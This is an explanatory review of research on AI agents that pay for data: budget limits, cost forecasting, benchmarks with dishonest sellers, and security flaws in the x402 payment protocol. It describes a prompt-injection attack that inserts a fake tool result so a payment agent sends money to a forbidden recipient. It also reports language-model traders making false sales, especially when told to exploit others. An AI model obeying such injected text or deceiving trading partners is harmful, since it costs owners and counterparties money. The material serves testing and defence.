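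This casts some doubt on the Budget Tracker, whose tests did not compare it with an unrelated sentence. With the quota held at 100, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BrowseComp by two points, less than the unrelated sentence did in the repair experiment. The two cases may still differ, because an agent can count its remaining searches but has no easy way to count tokens. Nabi and colleagues suggest testing this directly. Money is also easier to count than tokens, since each quote includes an exact price.

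Training may work better than prompting. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained small Qwen models with limits on steps, tokens or tool calls. Before training, the larger model solved only 37 percent of tasks within a limit of 36 steps, even though it was reminded every turn how many steps were left. Training with penalties for overspending made the models better at staying within budget and at solving tasks within it, including at budgets they hadn't encountered in training.

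One of the simplest rewards tested was zero for any run over budget, the same rule as in the formal problem, and it came close to the best results. A harsher version scored overspending −1, so that failing within budget ranked above succeeding over budget. Models trained with the harsher version generally kept to the budget best but solved fewer tasks. No method kept every run within budget, so even a trained agent needs a hard spending limit.

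Liu, Tian and colleagues argue against relying on training because tools, prices and reliability change after training ends. Lamb and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the behaviour carries over to new tasks and budgets. But their tools had no individual prices, so the experiment can't show whether a trained agent would adjust if the price of a filing doubled.

### Whether agents can forecast cost and success

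An agent that compares tools by price ÷ p needs a good estimate of p. If it estimates that the $0.05 tool works half the time, it will calculate an expected cost of $0.10 when the true figure is $0.20, and will pick the wrong tool.

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, tested this kind of self-knowledge. They showed six models 93 software-repair tasks and asked each model for its chance of success and the number of tokens it would need. They then compared the forecasts with actual runs. Four of the models did as follows:

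| Model | Forecast success | Actual success | Forecast tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

Gemini needed 31 times as many tokens as it forecast. The actual runs let the models test and revise their work over many turns, and the forecasts may not have accounted for this. Still, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) also found that coding agents were poor at predicting their token use before starting.

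Fradkin and Krishnan next turned the forecasts into bids for work. A model that pays for its own computation, and owes a $2 penalty if it fails, breaks even at

bid = (computing cost + $2 × (1 − p)) ÷ p.

Without the penalty, this is the same calculation INTENT uses. If the computation costs $0.10, the right bid at the true success rate of 80.6 percent is about $0.61. GPT-5.2's average forecast leads to a bid of $1.32 and Gemini's to a bid of $0.26, although the two models were equally successful. In the simulated auctions, a model won a job if its bid was below a random price between $0 and $1. GPT-5.2 won 5.4 percent of the time and earned $0.006 per task, compared with the $0.385 it would have earned by correctly predicting which tasks it could solve. Gemini won 84.6 percent of the time and earned $0.303 per task. Its overconfidence was profitable because it could solve most of the tasks,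 but on harder ones the penalties would have added up.

Giving the models a summary of their past results improved their forecasts. On one measure, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from about 11 points to 6. But average profit did not improve, because the models still couldn't tell which tasks they would fail.

Forecasts made partway through a task have similar problems. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded five models working without a budget, then replayed each run and asked the model at every step how much more it would need, or whether the task was now impossible. All five underestimated more often than they overestimated. In runs that failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget.

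Even late warnings have some value. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping as soon as a model declared a task impossible would save 28 to 64 percent of the tokens used on failed runs, but lower overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 points. A similar rule for paid calls could keep an agent from spending its last $0.30 on a report it can't finish.

### Spending little and spending well

An agent can stay within its budget by giving up early. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) has 304 tasks designed to distinguish giving up early from good judgement. A keyword search cost 18 units, a broader web search 70 and a deep-research tool 260. Some questions needed the deep-research tool, while a cheap search was enough for others.

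For 115 questions that needed deep research, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units. Answering one cost about 322 units, so the two larger budgets were sufficient, but GPT-5.4 bought the research only zero, one and three times. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes bought deep research it didn't need. On 72 questions that a cheap search could answer, its use of deep research rose from 1.4 to 19.4 percent when its budget rose from 90 to 480 units.

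GPT-5.4 spent the least of the three models that Wu and colleagues tested with these tools, averaging 97 units per task, but it solved only 3.9 percent of tasks within budget. That works out at about 2,500 units per solved task, compared with about 860 for Claude Sonnet, which spent 207 units per task and solved 24 percent. Wu and colleagues conclude that "budget compliance is not budget conditioning", meaning that an agent can stay under a limit without considering the limit in any decision.

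The right kind of limit can sometimes improve those decisions. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), agents bought experimental data to work out what causes what. A budget 125 times larger raised the share of fully correct answers from 17 to 78 percent, mostly because the agent tested more possibilities, not because it tested them properly. Limiting the size of each purchase raised the share from 21 to 64 percent and made the agent run controlled experiments far more often. The best cap was 7, close to the 6.58 needed for a reliable result, so the cap worked by guiding the size of each purchase, which the agent chose badly on its own.

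The analyst could set a similar cap on each payment, but would need to know in advance what a sensible purchase costs. A $0.10 cap would block the $0.30 supplier dataset even if the report needed it. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes a market in small paid queries and identifies deciding what to buy next and when to stop as the central open problem. It recommends that the agent consult its owner when the cost of looking further approaches the value at stake. The analyst's agent might reach that point with $0.30 left, when buying the dataset would use up the rest of the budget.

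## Experiments with real payments and dishonest sellers

The budget experiments mostly assumed that sellers charge the stated price, and only once. A real seller might ask the analyst's agent to pay again for a filing it has already bought, or quote three cents for a filing listed at two. A $0.50 cap would allow both payments. Chen and colleagues' Agent Money Benchmark, published in November 2026, tested whether agents refuse such charges when the money is real.

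### How the benchmark works

Each of 12 models did 80 payment tasks and answered 76 research questions, for a total of 1,872 runs. The models made a real payment in USDC for every data purchase, through x402 on the Solana blockchain. The payment tasks used simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The research questions used live data on subjects such as shares, cryptocurrency and prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of future events.

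Of the payment tasks, 27 mainly tested calculation and accounting, 27 tested buying data within a budget, and 26 tested dealing with dishonest sellers. In each task, a client set a budget and asked for an answer and an expense report, and the agent chose the sellers.

Software graded these tasks by matching each charge on the blockchain to the seller's quote, the delivery and the agent's expense report, and by checking the final answer. An agent that valued a company correctly but paid twice for a filing failed the task.

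Research answers are harder to grade by rule, so DeepSeek V4 Pro scored each one out of 100 against a list of criteria for that question. The researchers then reviewed every score by hand, which matters because DeepSeek V4 Pro was also one of the 12 models tested.

### Where the agents went wrong

The agents failed 175 of the 960 payment runs. In 119 of those failures they made a money error, meaning a mistake in a payment or in keeping to the budget.

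| Model | Payment tasks passed (of 80) | Tasks with a money error | Dishonest-seller tasks passed (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 0 | 26 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 79 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 0 | 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78 | 0 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72 | 4 | 20 |
| Beam 1.0 | 61 | 10 | 16 |
| GLM 5.3 | 60 | 19 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 12 | 7 |
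| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 56 | 20 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 26 | 2 |

Five models made no money errors, while GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro made them on about a third of the tasks. An owner can't tell from a model's budgeting how well it handles dishonest sellers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 budget tasks but only 26.9 percent of the tasks with dishonest sellers.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split when models ran online shops for a simulated year and about a quarter of the suppliers were fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of 18 models, turning ¥100,000 into ¥1,431,425, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at avoiding fraud but only average on profit.

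Two tricks accounted for 112 of the 141 scams that Chen and colleagues recorded. When a seller quoted more than its listed price, agents accepted in 60 of 343 encounters, or 17.5 percent. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid in 52 of 108 encounters, or 48.1 percent. Some models faced more tricks than others because a seller could ask for a second payment only after an agent had bought something from it.

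The researchers also assigned each failed run one main cause. Duplicate payments and above-list prices caused 55 failures each, and wrong final answers caused 25. Expired quotes and unapproved sellers together caused only 10, so a list of approved sellers, one of the most common controls, would have prevented few of these failures.

### One filing, two charges

In one published example, the client wanted the combined market value of three companies and the profit on three event bets, with a data budget of $0.024. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each made 12 purchases at $0.001, which left each with $0.012. A seller called hoagoa-hub then asked each of them to pay again for a sheet of company filings.

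Sonnet paid the extra $0.001. Its total was

12 × $0.001 + $0.001 = $0.013,

and it failed for making a duplicate payment. Opus refused and bought the sheet from another seller for $0.010. Its total was

12 × $0.001 + $0.010 = $0.022,

and it passed. Both totals were within the budget.

Sonnet failed this task but spent $0.009 less than Opus, which passed. Judged on this task alone, Sonnet's choice looks reasonable, and Chen and colleagues don't explain why Opus needed another copy of the sheet. The stronger evidence against Sonnet comes from the full set of 80 tasks, in which each model received nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought. Opus paid none of them, but Sonnet paid all nine, so a seller that discovered this pattern could keep charging it for the same data.

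The example also shows that a good rule about duplicates is hard to write. A rule against paying the same seller twice for the same item would have stopped Sonnet. InfoQ's stricter suggestion, that an agent shouldn't pay two sellers for the same thing within an hour, would also have stopped Opus if the first copy had counted as a purchase.

### What ordinary code can catch

Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and listed prices before each payment. Neither check needs a language model, so an owner could build both into the software that approves payments instead of relying on the agent to do them.

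Tests of fraud detectors support the receipt check. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, the detector caught 410 of 411 simulated sessions in which an agent accidentally paid twice, with no dishonest seller involved. It could recognize the duplicate payments because each intended purchase had its own identifier. Without one, a second charge for a filing looks the same as a deliberate purchase of another copy.

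The price check did much worse, flagging only 3 percent of the cases in *Agentic Commerce Bench* where genuine sellers overcharged by 15 to 70 percent. In the simulated traffic, 14.6 percent of honest purchases also cost at least 15 percent more than the quoted price, so the detector allowed prices up to 1.45 times the expected amount to limit false alarms. Catching more of the overcharging would have meant refusing about a fifth of legitimate purchases.

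These results conflict less than they seem to. In Chen and colleagues' payment tasks, any quote above the listed price is a trap, so an agent that always refuses such quotes does well. In a market where list prices are often out of date, an agent following the same rule would reject some honest sellers. The analyst could still use the rule for filings, since another seller usually has the same document, but not for a dataset that only one company offers.

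Having a person review each doubtful charge is again too expensive. The median payment in the commercial data behind *Agentic Commerce Bench* was $0.007, so a $1.00 review would cost about 143 times as much. Running the detector on the test traffic would have cost $138, mostly for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. By the same estimate, reviews become worth their cost when the typical payment reaches about five cents. Below that, it makes more sense for a person to review an agent's whole record once enough suspicious charges have built up.

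### A fixed check on who gets paid

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) measured how much protection a fixed check adds when the model and the attack stay the same. The attacks came from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people tried to talk a payment agent into sending money to the wrong recipient. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attempts on 14 models in a simulated bank. In half of the planned runs, the bank carried out whatever transfer the model requested. In the other half, a program first compared the transfer with written rules on recipients and amounts.

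Three versions of the bank allowed some recipients and forbade others. Without the check, models sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs of these versions, or 0.18 percent. With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 runs. The check still allowed payments in 25,370 runs. It refused 187 of the 25,640 transfers that models requested, 148 of them because of the recipient.

A correct program that compares recipients with a list should never let a forbidden one through, so its zero failures mainly confirm that the software worked. The 140 failures by the models are more informative. They came from only 24 of the 790 contest sessions, and one session produced 67. In the most successful attack, people wrote a fake tool result into their message so that the model would treat the recipient as already verified. This attack caused 112 of the 140 failures and worked on seven of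 the 14 models. It could not work on the program, which checked the actual recipient and did not use the conversation.

The check also could not determine whether a payment was owed. In one version of the bank, the agent could pay a single approved recipient if the request came with the right documents. Of the 1,293 attack messages written for this version, 809 led all 14 models to pay that recipient. Uchibeke did not judge whether the money was owed. Sonnet's repeat payments were similar, because a permitted seller received a permitted amount for something the agent had already bought.

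Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check. He released the run data and analysis script so others can recompute the main figures. No real money moved, and each combination of model and attack ran once under each set of conditions.

### How the benchmark measures waste

A count of failed tasks treats a five-cent run and a two-dollar run alike. Chen and colleagues therefore also estimated how much of an owner's money produced nothing useful. The cost of a run is the data it bought plus inference, the computation a model performs to produce its output, at list prices. They then assigned each run a wasted fraction:

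- for a payment task, 0 if the agent passed and 1 if it failed;
- for a research question, the share of points the answer missed, so a score of 80 out of 100 gives 0.2.

For each part of the benchmark,

wasted share = sum of (cost × wasted fraction) ÷ sum of costs.

The headline figure assumes that an owner divides $100 equally between the two kinds of work:

waste per $100 = 50 × payment share + 50 × research share.

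Claude Fable 5.2 wasted 2.7 percent of its spending on payment tasks and 39.2 percent on research, which gives

50 × 0.027 + 50 × 0.392 = $20.95,

or $21.0 in the published results. This was the lowest figure, and GPT-6 Luna's $70.8 was the highest. The order at the top is uncertain. Fable's 95 percent interval runs from $12.5 to $29.4, and GPT-6.1 Sol, in second place with $24.6, has an interval from $9.4 to $35.9.

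*A duplicate charge of a tenth of a cent can make a whole run count as waste.* Sonnet's payment tasks cost $0.436 each on average, including inference. If the filing task cost about that much, the duplicate $0.001 charge added about $0.436 to Sonnet's measured waste, more than 400 times what the seller took. Chen and colleagues label $15.3 of Sonnet's $58.4 as "money loss", but dishonest sellers received only a tiny part of that $15.3. The measure makes sense for an owner who would have to discard the work after such an error, but an owner who can still use a correct valuation loses only the duplicate charge.

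Most of the waste among the best models came from poor answers rather than bad payments. One research question stated that the odds of a cut in US interest rates had jumped that day on Polymarket, a prediction market, and asked why. GPT-6 Astra spent $0.012 on a search and a web page, found that the odds of a rate rise had moved instead, and scored 72. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent $0.0225 on market listings, a search and event data, but never checked that it had the market for the right meeting, and scored zero. In another case, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna each paid $0.0075 for the same hourly prices, but GLM scored 87 and Luna scored zero.

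Fable 5.2, the best model at research, passed only 43 of the 76 questions. Gemini 4 Argon made no money errors but averaged 52 points on research, so an owner could trust it not to pay a bill twice and still get a poor report.

Weighting by cost also makes some models look much worse. Suppose a model answers one question for $0.10 and misses 10 percent of the points, then spends $1.90 on another and misses 70 percent. On average it missed 40 percent, but

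($0.10 × 0.1 + $1.90 × 0.7) ÷ $2.00 = 67 percent

of the money counts as wasted. All 12 models tended to spend more on the questions they answered badly, probably because hard questions take longer and go wrong more often. GPT-6 Astra had the largest gap. It missed 31.2 percent of the points on average, but its wasted share was 65.5 percent.

The ranking depends on how the owner divides the money between the two kinds of work. Fable 5.2 wastes the smallest share until payment tasks make up about 83 percent of spending. Above that, GPT-6.1 Sol wastes the least, and above 97 percent, GPT-6 Astra does. If the calculation uses each model's own spending instead of an equal split, Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with 20.2 percent wasted and Fable second with 24.4 percent, even though Fable wasted a smaller share than Opus on both kinds of work. Opus ranks higher because about 63 percent of its spending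 went to payment tasks, where both models wasted little, compared with about 41 percent of Fable's.

### The purchases are the small part of the bill

Inference made up between 58.4 and 99.9 percent of what the models spent on research. These are the averages per question for five of them:

| Model | Data | Inference | Answer score | Estimated waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.0068 | $2.2028 | 73.6 | $0.87 |
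| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.0060 | $0.2852 | 68.4 | $0.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $0.0031 | $2.3578 | 62.9 | $1.29 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $0.0054 | $2.6893 | 43.5 | $2.33 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.0107 | $0.0150 | 42.4 | $0.02 |

The last column shows each model's average cost multiplied by its wasted share, which is the average amount wasted per question. Luna wasted a larger share of its spending than Fable 5.2, but that came to less than two cents a question, compared with 87 cents for Fable. Luna may be the better bargain for an owner who can easily spot a bad answer and try again, but probably not for an analyst who might act on a wrong figure.

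A session budget limits only the first column. If the analyst's agent ran on Fable 5.2 and the report took as much work as an average research question, the report would cost about $2.21, with less than a cent going to sellers. Choosing the two-cent filing over the three-cent one saves one cent. Switching from Fable 5.2 to GPT-6.1 Sol saves $1.92 per question but lowers quality by about five points.

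Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar imbalance. Seven agents each received $300 in a real bank account, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible within 72 hours. They spent about $360 on purchases and other transactions, used about $2,800 of inference, and earned nothing from customers. The instruction was open-ended, so the ratio doesn't carry over to short research tasks, but the $300 balances didn't limit the experiment's total cost.

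An owner can limit the cost of a whole task by adding a second cap on tokens or inference spending, but this cap can itself lower success, as in the program-repair experiment. Alternatively, the agent can pay for inference from the same wallet it uses to buy data. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, sells this kind of service. Circle, which issues USDC, lists BlockRun as a gateway through which customers pay for each request to models such as ChatGPT and Claude. One session budget could then cover both costs, although the agent might buy data and have no money left for the inference needed to analyze it.

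### How far the results carry over

Each model attempted each task once. A model that made no money errors in 80 tasks could still have a true error rate of nearly 4 percent on similar tasks, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a company running 200 such tasks a day might see money errors in seven or eight of them, if its sellers cheated as often as those in the benchmark. Real sellers may cheat much less. The researchers chose how many traps to set, so the results show how likely an agent is to fall for a trick it meets but don't measure how often it will meet one.

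All the simulated sellers also shared one receiving wallet, so agents couldn't use the payment address to tell a genuine seller from an impostor. They could make that check in a real market, and some agents might do better with it.

The hand review of research scores also deserves some caution, because the researchers knew what the automatic grader had decided, and such graders can be unreliable. When Uchibeke had two models judge the outcome of each attack, one missed 35.6 percent of the unpermitted transfers confirmed by the payment records. The payment tasks avoid this weakness because software graded them from the records.

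BlockRun has a commercial interest in agents that pay for services, since it runs a gateway and a directory of x402 sellers. Its benchmark results aren't very favorable to that business, because seven of the 12 models made money errors. But its recommendation to give agents spending authority according to their test results makes such tests more valuable. The company published its results and several purchase records, so outsiders can check at least part of the work.

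Real sellers can also adapt to the buyer, and some of them will be agents too. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market for second-hand goods in which language models did both the buying and the selling. Each of five models in turn controlled 20 of the 100 traders for a simulated week. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4 percent of the sales these traders agreed to make went through even though the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4 percent, and to 55.5 percent for GPT-5.4. In all of these sales, both sides had confirmed that the transaction was complete.

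A filing is easier to verify than a used phone, because the agent can read it as soon as it arrives. But the analyst's agent also relies on claims it can't verify from the document alone, such as that the figures are the latest. In the second-hand market, sellers made false claims without being told to, and an agent that sells data for its owner might do the same.

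## Security tests of per-call payment systems

In the experiments so far, the payment software mostly worked and the agents made the mistakes. Security researchers have looked for cases where the agent chooses sensibly but the exchange of money for data still fails.

When the analyst's agent agrees to buy a company filing for two cents, it should pay that amount once, and the seller should deliver the requested filing once. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote five such rules for x402 in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*. Li and colleagues wrote four in their study of five attacks on the protocol.

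Ling and colleagues' rules mainly protect the seller. They require a confirmed payment behind every delivery, for at least the full price. A purchase in which the buyer pays and gets nothing, or pays too much, breaks neither requirement. Li and colleagues also protect the buyer, because they require that, for each authorisation,

number of deliveries = number of settled payments.

### What the researchers tested

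Both studies combined theory with attacks on working software. Li and colleagues used a formal model of x402 to prove when their rules hold. They then sent more than 25,000 payment requests through private blockchains and Base's test network, where the money has no value. They also tried some of the attacks on live services.

Ling and colleagues examined Coinbase's four official software kits. They attacked Coinbase's facilitator and an AI service built on tools from the blockchain company Thirdweb, using only their own accounts and tiny sums. They also surveyed the 24,875 resources listed in Coinbase's catalogue.

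In a later study, *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sent deliberately flawed payments to 15 facilitators that together handle 99 percent of x402 transactions. Every facilitator broke at least one of their eight security rules, and the researchers found 31 vulnerabilities in all.

### A web answer cannot be taken back

If a seller sends a filing before the payment settles, it can't take the filing back if the payment then fails. If the seller waits for settlement, the buyer has paid before receiving anything.

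A recently settled payment can still disappear, because the computers in a blockchain network occasionally replace the latest blocks of transactions with others. Li and colleagues simulated a seller's server that delivered immediately, assuming a 5 percent chance of such a replacement and a delay of 0.4 seconds. The seller delivered but lost the payment in 5.18 percent of cases, which mostly reflects the 5 percent they assumed. They saw no natural replacements on Base's test network.

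Waiting for three blocks took about 6 seconds, and waiting for twelve took about 25. Li and colleagues recommend waiting for at least three blocks for purchases under $1 and at least twelve for those above $10. Waiting for three blocks each time would add less than a minute to the analyst's nine purchases, but about 100 minutes to a thousand consecutive calls.

### When the buyer pays and gets nothing

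An x402 "exact" signature fixes who receives the money but not who may submit the payment. Someone who sees the signed authorisation on its way to the seller, for instance through a logging tool, could submit it first. The seller still receives the money, but when its facilitator tries to settle, the blockchain rejects the authorisation's one-time number as already used, and the server treats the call as unpaid.

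Li and colleagues showed, on a live service that used test money, that a buyer can be charged and still be asked to pay. The buyer's wallet lost 0.0001 test USDC, but the server replied with status code 402 (Payment Required). An agent that pays such requests automatically might then pay again, so a two-cent filing would cost four cents.

The proposed fix is to have the buyer's signature name the facilitator and the settlement contract reject anyone else. In the tests, Coinbase's contract for "upto" payments already did this, but its Permit2 contract for "exact" payments did not. A seller could also check the blockchain for the transfer before refusing service.

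The same loss can happen without an attacker. Ling and colleagues describe a facilitator that stops waiting and reports a failure while the transaction is still pending. If the transaction later goes through, the buyer has paid but the seller's records show no payment.

### When the seller delivers and isn't paid

Li and colleagues sent the same signed payment to a live test service in 1,000 simultaneous requests. In the most successful round, the server fulfilled 248 requests but collected only one payment of $0.001.

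The one-time number worked as intended, since the blockchain accepted it only once. But the blockchain keeps no record of what the server delivers. With two requests, the failure looks like this:

| Event | One-time number on the blockchain | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Request A passes the check | unused | 0 |
| Request B passes the check with the same payment | unused | 0 |
| The server answers both | unused | 2 |
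| The facilitator settles A | used | 2 |
| The facilitator tries to settle B, and the blockchain refuses | used | 2 |

This is the same timing problem as two payments that each fit a budget but together exceed it, and the fix is similar. Before doing any work, the server has to record the payment's identifier and the requested item in one step that no other request can interrupt, and then refuse any repeat. Settling before delivery also helped in Li and colleagues' tests. When sent 50 copies of a payment, one software kit delivered 50 times if it settled in the background, but only once if it settled first.

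Coinbase's own facilitator was harder to exploit. Ling and colleagues ran 50 rounds of 20 simultaneous requests against it, using their own seller. The seller delivered twice for one payment in 6 percent of rounds, and never more than twice.

Other failures also let buyers obtain services for free:

| Cause | Test result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Many metered requests rely on one small allowance | the seller served 50 requests but collected for 4, losing 97.8% of the value | lock the maximum charge before starting work |
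| The seller serves requests faster than its facilitator settles them | the seller served 50 requests but collected for 5, losing 87.0% of the value | refuse new requests when settlement is at its limit |
| A shared cache, which stores copies of web pages, keeps a paid answer | the cache gave the answer to all 1,000 unpaid requests | mark paid answers as not to be stored |
| Software skips settlement when it redirects the buyer to a file | one of nine official server adapters delivered without charging | settle before redirecting |

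Li and colleagues ran the cache test, and Ling and colleagues found the other three. The first two involve the Thirdweb service, which sent its AI model's output as the model produced it and charged for it afterwards.

Most of these failures cost the seller money, so they don't directly threaten an owner's budget. They could still affect owners indirectly, because a seller that loses money this way has good reason to demand payment first, and the buyer then risks paying and receiving nothing.

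Facilitators can lose money too, because they pay the network fees. Wang and colleagues found one that carried out instructions hidden in a buyer's payment data. Such instructions could have moved money out of the facilitator's own wallet. They recommend that facilitators accept only payments in a narrowly defined form and cap fees.

### When a payment for one item buys another

Because an x402 signature doesn't include the item, a buyer can sign a payment for one item and attach it to a request for another at the same price. This worked in all 100 of Ling and colleagues' trials. None of Coinbase's four official kits had a sound check against it. The Java kit, for example, compared the requested web address with a field that the buyer could change because it was outside the signature.

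The seller still receives the right amount, but it can lose control over who gets what. A buyer might use a payment for a public document to open one that the seller meant to restrict, or to get around a limit on the number of requests. In Coinbase's catalogue, 38 percent of hosts (331 of 868) had groups of items at the same price.

Ling and colleagues propose adding a digest of the whole request to the data the wallet signs. MPP's optional digest has a similar purpose.

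### Prices that depend on hidden work

Checking the agreed price is harder when the seller charges by the amount of computing used. Many AI models produce hidden reasoning tokens before they answer. Suppose the analyst's agent pays a model to summarise a filing and receives 200 tokens of text. The seller charges for 2,000 and says the model used the other 1,800 for reasoning. The agent can count the 200 tokens, but it can't tell whether the model used 1,800 hidden tokens or only 800. An "upto" ceiling limits the bill, but it doesn't help the agent check whether the amount is correct.

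The seller could avoid this dispute by charging only for the text the buyer receives. But then a buyer can choose requests that need a lot of hidden work, which the seller has to pay for. Ling and colleagues proved that no price based only on visible output can be both fair to ordinary buyers and safe for the seller.

Their theorem considers one visible answer that a model could reach with more or less hidden reasoning. It uses four quantities:

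- C_min is the seller's lowest cost of producing that answer.
- C_max is the highest cost of producing the same answer.
- P is the price, which depends only on the visible answer.
- Θ (theta) is the largest number of hidden tokens per visible token that the request can cause.

An honest buyer whose answer took the least work pays P ÷ C_min times what it cost. A buyer who causes the most work makes the seller spend C_max ÷ P times what it earns. When these two ratios are multiplied, the price cancels out:

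(P ÷ C_min) × (C_max ÷ P) = C_max ÷ C_min ≥ 1 + Θ.

The last step assumes that hidden tokens cost at least as much as visible ones and that the range of possible costs is wide enough. Since the product of the two ratios is at least 1 + Θ, at least one of them must be √(1 + Θ) or more.

For example, if each token costs $0.0001 and a 100-token answer might need 0 to 800 hidden tokens, the answer costs between $0.01 and $0.09, and Θ is 8.

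| Price | Price ÷ cost with no hidden tokens | Cost ÷ price with 800 hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 1 | 9 |
| $0.03 | 3 | 3 |
| $0.09 | 9 | 1 |

A price of $0.01 is fair, but the seller can lose $0.08 on a request. Raising the price to $0.09 prevents that loss, but an honest buyer may then pay nine times the cost. The best compromise is $0.03, where the seller's cost is at most three times the price and the buyer pays at most three times the cost (√9 = 3).

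The theorem describes the worst case. A seller whose customers mostly make ordinary requests could charge the average cost and break even, although some customers would subsidise others. The risk of losing money is greater when the buyers are software that can find the most expensive requests and repeat them.

Ling and colleagues estimate that hostile requests could cost between 35 and 3,213 times as much as simple ones, depending on the model. The highest figure, for OpenAI's o3, overstates the hidden work because it is the product of an estimated 15.3-fold increase from hidden tokens and an estimated 210-fold increase in visible text. A seller that charges per visible token would be paid for the longer text. For o3, the theorem implies a minimum ratio of √15.3, or about 3.9.

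The larger figure is more relevant to sellers that charge a fixed price per request. Ling and colleagues found up to 2,835 catalogue listings where the computing cost could vary, and almost all of them had a fixed price. The median price was one cent.

Sellers can reduce the problem by limiting hidden work. If the seller in the example stops the model after 300 hidden tokens, the highest cost falls to $0.04. A price of $0.02 then brings both ratios down to 2. But the model may stop before it has solved a hard problem.

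Ling and colleagues combined a token limit with a surcharge for expected reasoning and a settlement after every 1,000 tokens. None of their 500 test attacks succeeded against these defences, which added about 28 milliseconds to a typical request. The researchers say hidden work can still cause limited losses.

The alternative is to make the hidden count verifiable. Ling and colleagues cite an auditing method called CoIn, which detected 94.7 percent of inflated token counts in its developers' tests. If buyers can trust the count, sellers can charge for hidden tokens directly, and the theorem no longer applies because the price doesn't depend on visible output alone.

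### Private data in payment requests

A purchase can also reveal information that the agent's owner wanted to keep private. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) identifies three places where such information can appear: the item's web address, its description and the stated reason for the purchase. The address might contain a patient's name. The seller and the facilitator receive this information before any money moves, and neither typically has a data-protection agreement with the owner.

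Stantchev built a filter that removes personal data from these fields before the agent pays. In a test on 2,000 invented requests, it found every email address, card number, bank account number and US social security number, but only 55 percent of names. It often missed names in web addresses, such as "john-smith", because they lack the capital letters and surrounding words that help software recognise a name. The filter was fast, with 99 percent of checks taking less than 6 milliseconds. Stantchev put personal data in about 36 percent of the requests, based on an assumption about real traffic.

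Filtering the payment can't hide the full web address from the seller, because the agent's first, unpaid request already includes it. In the message format that Wang and colleagues describe, the seller also sends that address to the facilitator, so deleting it from the agent's payment may not hide it from the facilitator either.

The analyst may also worry less about personal data than about rivals learning which manufacturer the firm is researching. A filter for personal data would let the manufacturer's name through. On a public blockchain, anyone who can identify the agent's wallet can see which sellers it pays.

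### A402: tying payment to delivery

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A402*, propose a system in which the seller can't collect payment without delivering the result. It relies on trusted hardware, a protected environment in a processor that can prove which program it ran and that even the computer's operator can't alter. A service called a vault, which also runs on trusted hardware, acts for the buyer:

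1. The vault sets aside the price from money that the buyer has deposited in a payment channel.
2. The seller's trusted hardware does the work and encrypts the result with a secret key.
3. The seller sends the encrypted result with an incomplete signature, which only that key can complete.
4. The vault checks the incomplete signature and approves the payment on condition that the seller reveals the key.
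5. The seller reveals the key to collect its money. The vault decrypts the result and passes it to the agent.

If the vault stops responding, the seller can collect through the blockchain instead, but it has to publish the completed signature, from which the vault can work out the key. Cryptographers call this technique an adaptor signature.

A402's prototype handled up to 2,875 requests a second and took about 0.35 seconds for each, but the test used a fixed 0.2-second pause in place of a real service. The A402 paper also reports fees of $3.35 for 100 calls, compared with $95.02 under x402, assuming fees on Ethereum's main network and a separate x402 transaction for every call. At Coinbase's rate of $0.001 per transaction, those 100 x402 payments would cost $0.10. MPP sessions and x402's batch settlement also avoid a transaction per call, so the stronger argument for A402 is its guarantee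 of delivery.

That guarantee would require sellers to run their services on trusted hardware, and the design doesn't protect against attacks that extract secrets from the hardware through side channels, such as timing. The hardware can prove that an approved program produced the filing, but not that the filing is current or useful to the analyst.

### Which flaws have been fixed

Developers have fixed some of these flaws. Ling and colleagues report that in March 2026 the x402 project began keeping records of Solana payments for 120 seconds so that facilitators could recognise duplicates. They recommend a similar safeguard for Base and other Ethereum-compatible blockchains.

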